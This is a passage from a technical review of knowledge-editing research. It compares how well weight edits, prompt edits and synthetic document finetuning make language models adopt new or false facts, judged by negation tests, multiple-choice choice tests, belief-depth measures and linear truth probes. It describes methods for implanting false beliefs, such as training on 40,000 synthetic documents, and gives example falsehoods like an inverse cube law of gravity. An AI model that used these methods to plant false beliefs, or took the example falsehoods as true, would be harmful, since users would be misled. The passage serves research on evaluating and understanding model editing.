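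With Llama 3 on the MQuAKE part of AKEW, GRACE scored higher than ManiEdit on detail questions, 40.0 to 32.7. GRACE also did better on the original questions.

The evidence that ManiEdit preserves the rest of the model is stronger. After 500 ManiEdit edits to a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 70.4% to 64.9%, while AnyEdit reduced it to below 10% within the first 100 edits. On Llama 3, doubling the number of edits to 1,000 lowered ManiEdit's ROUGE-L on UnKEBench by only two points. DynEdit's tests of repeated editing stop at 32 edits, and its scores were already declining by then.

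## 2025–2026: Whether an edited model has taken in the fact

A model edited to give Cairns as Australia's capital may write "Cairns" unaided and satisfy a judge, yet still not treat Cairns as the capital. The edit may only have made "Cairns" more likely to follow any mention of Australia. The "loud facts" found in 2023, which affected sentences about other subjects, were an early sign of this.

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) suspect that locate-and-edit methods normally exploit a quirk of the network instead of getting the model to take in the fact. These methods search for a small change that makes the model produce a target word, with little penalty for producing it in other sentences about the same subject. Liu and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack on an image classifier, where faint noise makes the network label a picture of a panda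 as a gibbon.

### Editing with "is" and testing with "is not"

To look for such shortcuts, Liu and colleagues applied nine locate-and-edit methods, including MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit, to Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), both from 2024. They made 2,000 edits from each of four datasets, in batches of 100. One edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English. They wrote each edit as a plain statement and as a negated one, and tested each version with both a plain and a negated prompt. The table shows how often Llama 3 gave exactly the new answer (such as "English") after AlphaEdit's edits.

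| Edit sentence | Test prompt | CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE | Wiki-Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| … is English | … is | 95.6 | 94.2 | 91.4 | 65.4 |
| … is English | … is not | 73.1 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 4.2 |
| … is not English | … is not | 96.0 | 93.6 | 89.8 | 64.2 |
| … is not English | … is | 83.0 | 86.8 | 73.2 | 36.2 |

A model that had taken in the edit should score low in the second and fourth rows. On CounterFact, though, Llama 3 answered "English" to between 67% and 77% of the negated prompts with all nine editors, so an edit stating that her mother tongue is *not* English usually made the model say that it is.

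The way these editors work makes both results less surprising. The subject comes before "is" or "is not", so the model's vector at "Darrieux" is the same in both cases. The edited layers therefore return the same new value, and only later processing can account for "not". When the edit sentence itself contains "not", the editor has to make "English" the likely next word, which it can do by making "English" more likely everywhere.

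Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets, but their results on Wiki-Counterfact don't fit that claim. On that dataset, Llama 3 gave the new answer to only 4–8% of negated prompts, and Qwen2.5 to 2–15%. Failed edits can't explain these low rates, since Llama 3 edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 77.5% of plain prompts and 6.2% of negated ones. When the edit itself was negated, 34–56% of plain prompts on this dataset still drew the answer that the edit had denied.

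The low figures may be partly due to the prompts' wording. A Wiki-Counterfact prompt such as "The name of the child of Kanye West is not" could naturally continue with "known". The same negated prompts scored 76–81% on Llama 3 under the lenient rule, which only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. Some other word was therefore often more probable than both answers.

That lenient rule is a poor test of negation. An unedited model that has learned that Darrieux's mother tongue is French should give "English" a higher probability than "French" after "is not". Yet it would get the same bad mark as an edited model that ignores "not".

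### Unedited models ignore "not" too

The negation results don't include the unedited models, which is a serious gap. A model that repeats facts from its training when the question negates them will do the same with edited facts, however well it has absorbed them.

Later work on unedited models gives a rough control. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not" or a similar expression into questions that eight models had answered correctly. The models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did so most often. More recent commercial models also repeated their answers, with rates of about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

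AlphaEdit's CounterFact scores on Llama 3 imply a similar rate. The model repeated 73.1 of every 95.6 new answers, or 76%, when the prompt was negated, assuming that every edit that produced the new answer on the negated prompt also did so on the plain one. Unedited Llama 3.1 repeated 57% of its answers on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 86.5% on unfinished sentences from RippleEdits. By this rough comparison, which mixes two model versions and two ways of scoring, edited facts persisted under negation about as often as ordinary knowledge. On Wiki-Counterfact they persisted far less often, about 6% of the time.

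Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. In Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, "not" makes certain attention heads attend less to the words that supply the answer. One head's attention to those words fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the original. Editing methods are designed to make the new answer very probable, so a model might repeat an edited answer despite this suppression more often than most other answers.

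Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, show that "not" can affect a model even when it answers wrongly. They gave unedited models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 gave the right answer the higher probability for 95.2% of plain prompts and 50.5% of negated ones, and Qwen2.5 did so for 93.5% and 57.6%, where guessing would score 50%. Yet adding "not" shifted the balance towards the right answer in at least 95% of pairs. Attention in the later layers shifted it back towards familiar associations, and switching that attention off raised Llama 3.1's score on negated prompts to 67.8%.

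The same measurement would improve the test for edited models by showing whether "not" lowers the odds of an edited answer as much as the odds of an answer learned in training. Without that comparison, the high scores on negated prompts are weak evidence that editing caused the models' trouble with negation, since they had it before they were edited. When *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) used AlphaEdit to add negated statements, the models handled negated text only slightly better.

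### Asking whether the new fact is true

In a second test, without negation, Liu and colleagues put the new fact in a sentence, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", tell the model to act as a strict fact-checker, and ask for "True" or "False". On CounterFact, Qwen2.5 gave the new answer to 93.4% of plain prompts after MEMIT's edits but called only 37.3% of the new facts true. Llama 3 did better, calling 64.6% of the new facts true after MEMIT's edits (compared with 98.2% on plain prompts) and 76.5% after AlphaEdit's (compared with 95.6%).

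These drops are harder to dismiss than the negation results, because the model only has to agree with a plain statement of the edit. They still overstate the problem somewhat, because Liu and colleagues left out facts that the model called true both before and after editing but apparently kept those that went from true to false. Suppose a model accepts 200 of 1,000 new facts before editing. After editing, it accepts 100 of those 200 and 400 of the other 800, which is 50% of each group. Leaving out the 100 facts it accepted both times lowers the reported rate to 400 out of 900, or 44%. The effect should be small for CounterFact, because a model has little reason to accept its false facts before editing.

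The test also doesn't check whether a model answers "True" too often. After edits with EMMET, a relative of MEMIT, Qwen2.5 produced the new answer for only 38.2% of MQuAKE prompts but answered "True" for 74.1% of the new facts. Some of those answers probably came from a general bias towards "True". Also asking about the old fact, which should now be false, would reveal this bias.

The two tasks also differ in their prompts, not only in the form of the answer. The edit uses a bare sentence, while the fact-checking prompt adds instructions and a chat format. Liu and colleagues consider the tasks about equally difficult, but they don't report how often the unedited models call a fact true when they can complete the sentence correctly. For ordinary knowledge that rate is surely below 100%, and only how far edited models fall below that rate would count against editing.

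### Producing the new answer but choosing the old one

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a multiple-choice self-assessment in which an edited model chooses between the old and new answers. They first record an unedited Llama 3's answers to 1,000 ZsRE questions. When asked who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, for example, the model names Aubert. The edit installs the right answer, John Russell Hind, and the edited model then picks one of the two by letter. One version adds a third option, "I am uncertain".

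The term "surface compliance" describes a model that writes the new answer unaided but doesn't choose it from a set of options. The table compares the models' choices with conventional scores for three editors built for long sequences of edits. All figures are percentages.

| Editor | Teacher forcing | Exact match, unaided | Judge model | New answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
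| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 37.3 |

With teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier words of the answer, the three editors score within seven points of each other. When the model has to choose an answer, AlphaEdit scores far higher than the other two, which barely improve on the unedited model. (The paper's text places those two below the unedited model, but its detailed results place them slightly above it.) If both columns cover the same 1,000 facts, at least 30.6% of RLEdit's edits must be surface compliance, since the model produced 72.5% of the new answers but chose only 41.9%.

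Probabilities can mislead as well. Gu and colleagues measured the margin

$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = \log P(\text{new answer}\mid x) - \log P(\text{old answer}\mid x)$$

which averaged 8.17 after RLEdit's edits. With natural logarithms, that makes the new answer typically about 3,500 times as probable as the old one when the model answers the question directly. Shown both, the same model still chose the new answer less than half the time.

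Small differences in the last column mean little. Gu and colleagues tried three wordings of the test on the unedited model, with the options in either order. Order changed the model's average score by only one to two points, but the averages ranged from 38% to 51% depending on whether "uncertain" was an option, compared with 33.7% in the main results. RLEdit's eight-point gain is smaller than that range. Gu and colleagues didn't repeat the check on edited models. Their template also lists the old answer first, so an edit that made the model more likely to answer "A" would look like a return to the old fact.

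### Passages that support or contradict the edit

In another test, the model read a short passage before choosing. Some passages supported the old answer, some the new one, some a third answer that wasn't among the options, and others were irrelevant. The figures are again the percentage of cases where the model chose the new answer.

| Passage | No edit | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
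| Supports the old answer | 14.0 | 5.9 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| Supports the new answer | 88.5 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| Supports a third answer | 31.5 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 30.1 |
| Irrelevant | 17.6 | 69.4 | 21.9 | 20.0 |

Given a passage supporting the old answer, the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer only 5.9% of the time, down from 79.4% and less often than the unedited model given the same passage. An irrelevant passage lowered this share by only ten percentage points for AlphaEdit but roughly halved it for the other two editors and the unedited model. A passage supporting a third answer also made the AlphaEdit model give the new answer less often, and when it could answer "uncertain", it did so much more often.

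Gu and colleagues conclude that editing makes a model more sensitive to passages supporting either the old answer or the new one. The averages support this only for passages that favour the old answer. A passage supporting the new answer raised the unedited model's score by 55 points, RLEdit's by 47, UltraEdit's by 52 and AlphaEdit's by 14, though AlphaEdit started from a much higher score. Gu and colleagues base their claim on a separate comparison, which, according to a figure caption, used only cases of surface compliance. In those cases the edited model had failed to choose the new fact, so its score had more room to rise. An appendix implies that the comparison used a different set of facts, so the claim is uncertain.

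The old fact evidently remains available after an edit. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues also found, using other prompts, that models with near-perfect editing scores were still prone to giving the original answer. They called this superficial editing and traced part of it to attention heads in later layers that still carry the original fact. AlphaEdit changes layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3, so it could leave those heads unchanged.

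### Editing the same fact three times

Most sequential tests edit each fact only once. Gu and colleagues edited 1,000 facts to the right answers, then to false answers, then back to the right ones. If edits were fully reversible, the scores in the third round would match those in the first.

| Editor | Round 1: right answer | Round 2: false answer | Round 3: right answer again |
|---|---|---|---|
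| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

AlphaEdit lost 23 points between rounds 1 and 3. RLEdit ended below the unedited model's 33.7%. UltraEdit ended close to its round 1 score, but it had gained very little in that round. Gu and colleagues attribute the losses to residues of the earlier, conflicting edits.

For AlphaEdit, there is a plausible mechanism. During a sequence of edits, it adds the keys of earlier edits to the set that it tries to protect. When the same question comes up again, the editor has to both preserve and change the layer's output for one key. Suppose the new value lies a distance $g$ from the current output, the editor has already edited this key $n$ times, and it gives every term equal weight. It then moves the output by the $d$ that minimizes

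$$n\,d^2 + (d-g)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{g}{n+1}$$

In a one-dimensional example, the output starts at 0, the right answer is at 1 and the false one is at −1. The first edit moves the output all the way to 1. The second should move it to −1 but covers only half the distance and stops at 0. The third covers a third of the distance back to 1 and stops at 0.33, although the same edit reached 1 in round 1. Real edits involve thousands of dimensions and a penalty on the size of the update, so this example shows only how a residue could arise.

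The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of making many edits. The model had received 3,000 edits by the end of round 3, compared with 1,000 after round 1, and AlphaEdit becomes less effective over long sequences even when every edit concerns a different fact. Replacing the first two rounds with 2,000 unrelated edits would show how much of the 23 points comes from contradiction.

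### Is choosing an answer a different skill?

A defender of editing could reply that these tests change the task. The edit trains the model to write "John Russell Hind", but the correct answer on the test is the letter "B". People often recognize a name that they couldn't have recalled, so someone can do better at recognition than at recall without having failed to learn the name.

Results from the unedited model support this reply. Before any edit, it chose the new answer over the one it had written itself in 33.7% of cases, even though Gu and colleagues had kept only answers that the model repeated after reading its own supporting passage. Most of the new answers are true, so the model may have chosen them because it had already learned them. Either way, a score of 100% is the wrong standard, because the unedited model chose its own answers at most 66% of the time. After AlphaEdit's edits,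 the model chose the new answers 79% of the time.

But the reply doesn't hold for RLEdit. Its edits produced nearly as many right answers in free text as AlphaEdit's but scored 37 points lower on the same multiple-choice questions. The edited model could still handle the format, since it chose the new answer 89% of the time when the prompt included a supporting passage. Without the passage, it had to draw the fact from its weights and often couldn't.

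AlphaEdit does worse on other multiple-choice tests. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses four-option questions that cover related facts as well as the edited one. After training on ten examples with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 got 25% right, the score expected from guessing. Luo and colleagues also counted how often edited models supported contradictory statements, such as Paris being the capital of both France and Germany. Because accuracy was so close to chance, some of those contradictions may also be guesses.

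Even a high multiple-choice score doesn't prove that a model treats the new fact as true. If the edit has merely tied "Hind" to "14 Irene", the model will pick the option containing "Hind", and might do so for any question about the asteroid. Asking a different question with the same options, such as who *named* 14 Irene, would help to distinguish this association from acceptance of the fact. Anthropic uses a broader standard, belief depth, which also covers indirect reasoning and resistance to argument.

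The content of an edit may matter as much as the editing method. *Beyond Memorization*, a study of medical facts, found that installing a short answer often produced a superficial update that generalized poorly. The model learned more deeply when it wrote out a rationale and the editor installed that instead.

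## 2025–2026: Prompt edits and weight edits compared as ways to test a model

A prompt edit and a weight edit can give a model the same false fact, but they test different abilities. A prompt edit tests whether the model can reason from a premise it has just read, even one that contradicts what it learned in training. A weight edit tests whether the model recalls the fact without seeing it in the prompt and uses it when a question depends on it.

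In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A tester could install this fact with either a prompt edit or a weight edit, then tell the model that a dark pan needs an oven 25°F cooler than usual and ask what temperature to use for a cake in one.

| Answer | Likely meaning after a prompt edit | Likely meaning after a weight edit |
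|---|---|---|
| 425°F | The model reasoned from the premise | The model recalled the new fact and used it |
| 325°F | It fell back on what it learned in training | The edit failed, didn't reach this wording, or lost out to the old fact |
| 450°F | It repeated the premise and skipped the subtraction | It reasoned badly, or the edit only tied "450" to cakes |
| Garbled text | Unlikely, since the weights haven't changed | The edit damaged the model |

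If a model answers 325°F after a prompt edit, the premise is in the prompt and the weights are intact, so the model plausibly either overrode the premise with its old knowledge (disbelief, for short) or failed to connect the premise with the question. After a weight edit, the same answer could also come from a poor editing method or from damage to the model's reasoning.

Running all four combinations of weights and prompt helps separate these explanations. As before, $f$ is the new fact and $\Delta\theta$ is the change to the weights.

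| | Question alone | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | $P_{\theta}(y\mid x)$: what the model answered before | $P_{\theta}(y\mid f,x)$: whether it can reason from the fact |
| Edited weights | $P_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(y\mid x)$: whether it recalls and uses the fact | $P_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(y\mid f,x)$: whether the edit harmed its reasoning |

Ren and colleagues' portability tests of AlphaEdit compared the edited and unedited models, each with and without the relevant fact in the prompt. The unedited model could often use a fact that a retrieval system had placed in its prompt, so weak reasoning can't be the main reason the edited model scored low when given only the question. With the fact in the prompt, the edited model did worse than the unedited one, which is a sign that editing damaged it.

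Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using invented facts so that old knowledge could not interfere. They gave the facts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, either in its prompt or by fine-tuning. One set of facts named fictional celebrities and then described them, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The test gave the description and scored four possible names. The model was almost always right with all the facts in its prompt, but its accuracy was near zero after ordinary fine-tuning.

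The fine-tuned model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning had made it prefer other names that came at the end of training sentences. The gap between fine-tuning and prompting was smaller on other data, and neither did well on categories for which the model had seen only one fact.

Lampinen and colleagues largely closed the gap by having a language model infer reversals and other consequences from the facts in its prompt, then adding these to the training text. This improves the edit but makes the test less informative, because a model trained on a consequence may be recalling it instead of inferring it. The same doubt applies to any method that trains a model on the consequences of a new fact.

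### Training on documents that take the fact for granted

Synthetic document finetuning is one such method. Slocum and colleagues compared it with prompting and AlphaEdit on "belief depth", their term for how far an implanted fact behaves like one from the model's original training. They measured whether the model uses the fact in related tasks (generality), whether it keeps to the fact when challenged (robustness), and whether its internal vectors for the fact resemble those for true statements. "Belief" here is shorthand for these properties.

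Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from December 2024, and implanted one fact at a time. The 24 facts fall into four levels of plausibility. The "cutoff" is the date when the model's training data ends.

| Level | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
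| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The December 2024 uprising against Syria's government failed |

For each fact, the researchers started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true. For the prompt edit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation), and the researchers kept the one that worked best. Document training took four steps:

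1. A language model plans many types of document, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and then specific ideas for each type.
2. It writes 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and revises them to fit the description.
3. The researchers put a short tag in front of each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They train the model to predict all this text, using LoRA.

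The tag keeps the model from bringing up the fact everywhere. If it takes up the first $m$ tokens of a document $d$, the training loss leaves those tokens out:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t>m}\log P_\theta(d_t\mid d_{<t})$$

The model therefore learns to write such documents after seeing the tag, but not to produce the tag itself.

False answers usually began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Variety mattered most for deeper integration. When all 40,000 training texts paraphrased the same description, the model did about as well on direct questions as with varied documents, but much worse on questions about consequences. This is the pattern expected from surface compliance, and it suggests that repeating a fact in a few forms is a poor way to make it usable. Stating the fact clearly and consistently also helped, while citing real, respected institutions made almost no difference.

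### Using the fact and defending it

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the model practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked about consequences without mentioning the fact, such as safety rules for hot equipment in bakeries. Finally, they asked for rough estimates, like a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the scores left out ambiguous answers.

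Models edited by prompt or by document training used the false facts widely, though less often in practical tasks when the fact was egregiously false. AlphaEdit did poorly on all three tests. For instance, when asked to improve a trading algorithm, the prompted and document-trained models applied an invented theory that traders unconsciously favour prices in Fibonacci ratios. The AlphaEdit model mentioned Fibonacci price levels, which real traders use, but not the theory.

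These scores may partly measure how readily a model brings up the fact. For questions about consequences, the judge is told that an answer that never mentions the false claim generally agrees with the truth. This favours a system prompt that argues for the claim. It also favours document training, which makes a model mention its new fact more often, even where the fact is out of place. An edit that changed the model's knowledge without making it mention the fact more often would look weaker than it was.

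Document training held up better than prompting in the robustness tests. One test used a system prompt saying that the model had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. The document-trained model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly answered that it had been defeated. Document-trained models also mostly kept the inserted facts during a four-turn debate with another model and when asked to find errors in a text that assumed those facts. Prompted models often abandoned them, and AlphaEdit again did poorly.

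When a model drops a prompt-edited claim after being challenged, that isn't always a fault in the edit. The claim contradicts the model's training, and the model has just read that it is false, so dropping it is sensible. This matters little to a tester who wants to know how the model reasons from a premise, as long as the model accepts the premise when nobody challenges it. It matters much more to someone who wants the model to act as though the claim were true throughout a long conversation.

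Document training was weakest on egregiously false claims. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Across the 24 facts, how likely the unedited model was to choose the false option in a multiple-choice test explained roughly 60% of the variation in success on most measures.

The after-cutoff facts are weak evidence because the unedited model already tended to agree with them. The true events were surprising, so the false versions seemed more likely. The unedited model also declined to answer half the direct questions about these facts, compared with 20% after document training, and the scores exclude those refusals. One "false" fact on the published list, about attacks on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, describes a real event.

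Longer reasoning barely weakened facts implanted by document training. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the implanted and true answers during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. One answer mentioned the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still gave the implanted figure of 450°F. With AlphaEdit, by contrast, Ren and colleagues had found that a reasoning model often began with the edited answer and then rejected it. The comparison favours document training, though the two studies used different models and facts.

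A fact in the weights can withstand hostile debate and still be overridden by convincing written evidence in the prompt, which was much more effective than argument. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, the document-trained model often abandoned the false ones. The same kind of evidence swayed the unedited model towards the false facts about as easily.

### Belief or role-play?

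A model could pass many of these tests by pretending to believe the false facts. To check this, Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to do so. It did well on direct questions. When they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning, it did poorly, but the document-trained model did not.

They also trained models on chats that began with an instruction to pretend. Without the instruction, the models no longer gave the false facts. By contrast, labeling every document as synthetic and false reduced belief only in egregious facts. The models could recognize such labels when asked, but training on the text still changed their answers.

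*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that after document training, a model may still be role-playing a belief or expressing it only in some contexts. Checking that the training worked requires the same methods as checking what an unedited model believes, so it doesn't provide a model whose beliefs are known in advance. The gravity example supports this objection, since that model's apparent belief depended on how someone asked.

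### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe tries to get around this by looking at a model's internal vectors instead of its answers. The tester runs many true and false statements through the model and saves the vector $h$ at the last token of each, at one chosen layer. Logistic regression then finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best separate the two groups:

$$p(\text{true}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

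Suppose the vectors have only two components, with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$. If the statement that cakes bake at 450°F produces the vector (1.0, 0.5), then $w\cdot h = 1.5$ and the probability is 0.82. If the statement about 350°F produces (0.2, 1.2), then $w\cdot h = -0.8$ and the probability is 0.31. The probe classifies the first as true and the second as false, so by this measure the edit has succeeded.

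Slocum and colleagues trained their probe at layer 35 on 200 statements about which category something belongs to, such as whether a named business is a company or a plant. They counted an implanted fact as a success only if the probe classified the new version as true and the old version as false. Prompting and document training both succeeded for most facts apart from the egregious ones.

A direction that separates true from false statements could track something that usually accompanies truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. After a prompt edit, the probe may also be detecting that the new statement agrees with the false claim already in the prompt.

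Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that prompting the same Llama model produced much less internal change. Their system prompts told the model to be a historical person such as Darwin. They then used the probe to score false claims that the person would have accepted, for example that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. Prompting raised the scores of these claims relative to false claims the person would have rejected, but they stayed closer to the model's other falsehoods than to its truths.

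The two results may differ because Slocum and colleagues' prompts argued for the exact claim the probe later tested, while the role-play prompts described a character without stating the claims. Where the test statement appeared in the conversation probably doesn't explain the difference, since Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they copied the other team's method.

Their experiments also show that changing the weights doesn't guarantee a deeper effect than prompting. They fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in character, presented each false claim as the model's own answer, then challenged it. The model defended the claim only 14% of the time. On the probe's scale, where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training raised the claims' scores by just 0.05. A longer procedure, which trained the model on a written account of the character's worldview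 and on reflections in the character's voice, raised the defence rate to 62% but the claims' scores by only 0.12.

Slocum and colleagues also built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and used another 20 that they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. The implanted true facts make it harder for the probe to succeed by detecting signs of synthetic training text. It still identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but among those implanted by training on documents, it missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

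Even when the probe successfully detects a false fact, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it. When the researchers broke the probe's direction down into simpler features, some responded to false claims and hypothetical scenarios, as expected, but others responded to descriptions of things as normal. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may have picked out false facts partly from how the documents described them.

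### Was the comparison fair to AlphaEdit?

AlphaEdit replaces one object with another for a given subject, but the facts in these tests were stories. To use it, Slocum and colleagues turned each clause of a story into a one-sentence claim and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite it as a subject, an old object and a new one. This works for an oven temperature but not for a claim such as the Kansas amendment passing by a surprisingly narrow margin. If the rewritten claim left out the year and the state, the model couldn't link it to the rest of the story. If it included them, AlphaEdit's key vector also represented the extra words.

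They tried to improve the method's results by testing different ways of writing the claims and by making many rewrites of each one, but more rewrites brought no consistent gain. They describe AlphaEdit as changing the first matrix of the feed-forward part in one chosen layer, whereas the published method changes the second matrix in several layers. Either this is a slip in the description or they tested a different editor.

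Document training also had an advantage because the researchers developed their procedure on the Llama model they used for most tests. The procedure worked on Gemma and Qwen models too, but scores on some measures were about 20% lower.

A fairer test would give every method the same single fact, with no story, and measure belief depth. AlphaEdit would probably still do badly on the fact's consequences, because it did so on UniEdit and in Ren and colleagues' portability test, which both used single facts. It is much more certain that AlphaEdit has a disadvantage here than how large that disadvantage is.

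### How the scoring and the number of edits change the ranking

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, compared prompt and weight edits on simpler tasks and found that which editor did best could depend on the scoring rule. They tested four editors on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, models from 2019 and 2021. One put every new fact in the prompt, and another retrieved the four stored facts most similar to the question. The other two, LoRA and MEMIT, changed the model's weights. The table gives accuracy on CounterFact for GPT-J with 16 edits at a time, pooled across all the benchmark's question types.

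| Scoring rule | All facts in prompt | Retrieved facts | LoRA | MEMIT | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer more probable than the alternative | 79.4 | 80.0 | 68.8 | 86.6 | 61.4 |
| Right tokens, with teacher forcing | 39.1 | 36.5 | 35.6 | 31.2 | 9.5 |
| Right answer appears in 20 generated tokens | 51.1 | 50.5 | 44.2 | 46.2 | 20.0 |

MEMIT does best under the first rule, the usual one for CounterFact, but worse than both prompt editors under the other two. (The paper's text ranks MEMIT last under both, but LoRA did worse in generated text.) Whether changing the weights appears better than using the prompt therefore depends on the rule.

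The number of edits can also reverse the order. On MQuAKE, whose questions combine several facts, the unedited GPT-J scored 5.0%.

| Edits at once | All facts in prompt | Retrieved facts | LoRA | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 15.3 | 14.8 |
| 64 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 13.3 | 14.2 |
| 512 | 8.3 | 12.0 | – | 10.9 |
| 2,048 | 6.9 | 10.7 | 22.2 | 11.7 |

The prompt editor fell from first place to last, partly because 512 facts didn't fit in GPT-J's short prompt and the software cut off the excess. The low scores in that column are therefore weak evidence about current models. LoRA's 22.2% is also doubtful, since the same editor scored only 1.8% on RippleEdits with 2,048 edits.

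On RippleEdits, the unedited GPT-J model scored higher than all four editors when each made 16 edits at a time and answers were scored by whether they appeared in the generated text. Some of the benchmark's questions check whether the model has kept its earlier knowledge, and an unedited model passes those by definition. Combining them with questions about the new fact in one score can therefore favor an editor that changes nothing.

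Pohl and colleagues also checked 200 sets of generated answers by hand. Searching the text for the right answer seldom missed a correct reply, but it accepted more wrong ones as the text grew beyond about 30 tokens. In one case, an answer about where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked passed because it later gave Rome as his birthplace. Such accidental matches may explain why the retrieval editor gained on the plain prompt editor in longer answers. Ratings from a judge model with 32 billion parameters matched human ratings on 90–96% of answers, slightly more than the 88–92% for text search. Ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters matched on only 63–76%.

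### Access and cost

Outsiders who want to test a closed model can edit its prompt or use whatever training service its developer provides. Slocum and colleagues used OpenAI's training service to edit GPT-4.1 models. The service didn't accept plain documents, so they trained on invented conversations in which the assistant stated the false facts. The edits worked very well, especially in the largest model. Outsiders can therefore test a fact in the weights of a closed model, but they can't apply a probe to the model because they don't have its internal vectors.

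Generating 40,000 documents cost about $80 per fact with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano, excluding training. For the more plausible facts, far fewer documents were enough if the model trained on them repeatedly. For an egregious claim, that programmers skip code marked "ignore below", belief fell from 80% to 50% when the same amount of training used only 2,000 documents. A prompt edit needs no training, but its text takes up space in every conversation.

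An edit to the weights, unlike one in the prompt, is copied along with the model. It can also work in languages other than that of its training text. Models trained only on English documents gave the false facts as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

### What the model can notice

A model can read a prompt edit, so it may treat the task as a hypothetical or a test. A weight edit adds no text to the prompt, but the model can still notice the effects of document training. Without the tag and the web pages, the trained models sometimes named the implanted topic when asked what they had recently learned, but with both precautions they almost never could. However, they often revealed the implanted fact when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, probably because the documents had described it as surprising.

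Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about document training before using that technique to implant facts. The earlier training didn't reduce the model's belief in those facts, but the researchers caution that more capable models might respond differently.

### Side effects

A prompt edit leaves the weights unchanged but can affect every answer while it is present. Pohl and colleagues measured this with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On one version of the test, GPT-J's perplexity was 4.10 both without edits and after a single MEMIT edit, but a single new fact in the prompt raised it to 4.42. With 2,048 edits, it was 4.40 for MEMIT, 5.42 for the prompt editor and 93.1 for LoRA.

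The side effects of document training matter beyond experiments, because researchers now use such training to shape models' values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train models on synthetic documents about the models' behavior specification before the usual alignment training.

Training a model to state something that it still represents as false may change its behaviour on unrelated topics. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) implanted false versions of 12 recent events in Qwen3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model, in two ways. They generated one set of training answers by instructing a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other set, they described a world in which the outcome was true. They then removed these instructions and trained the final model only on the answers.

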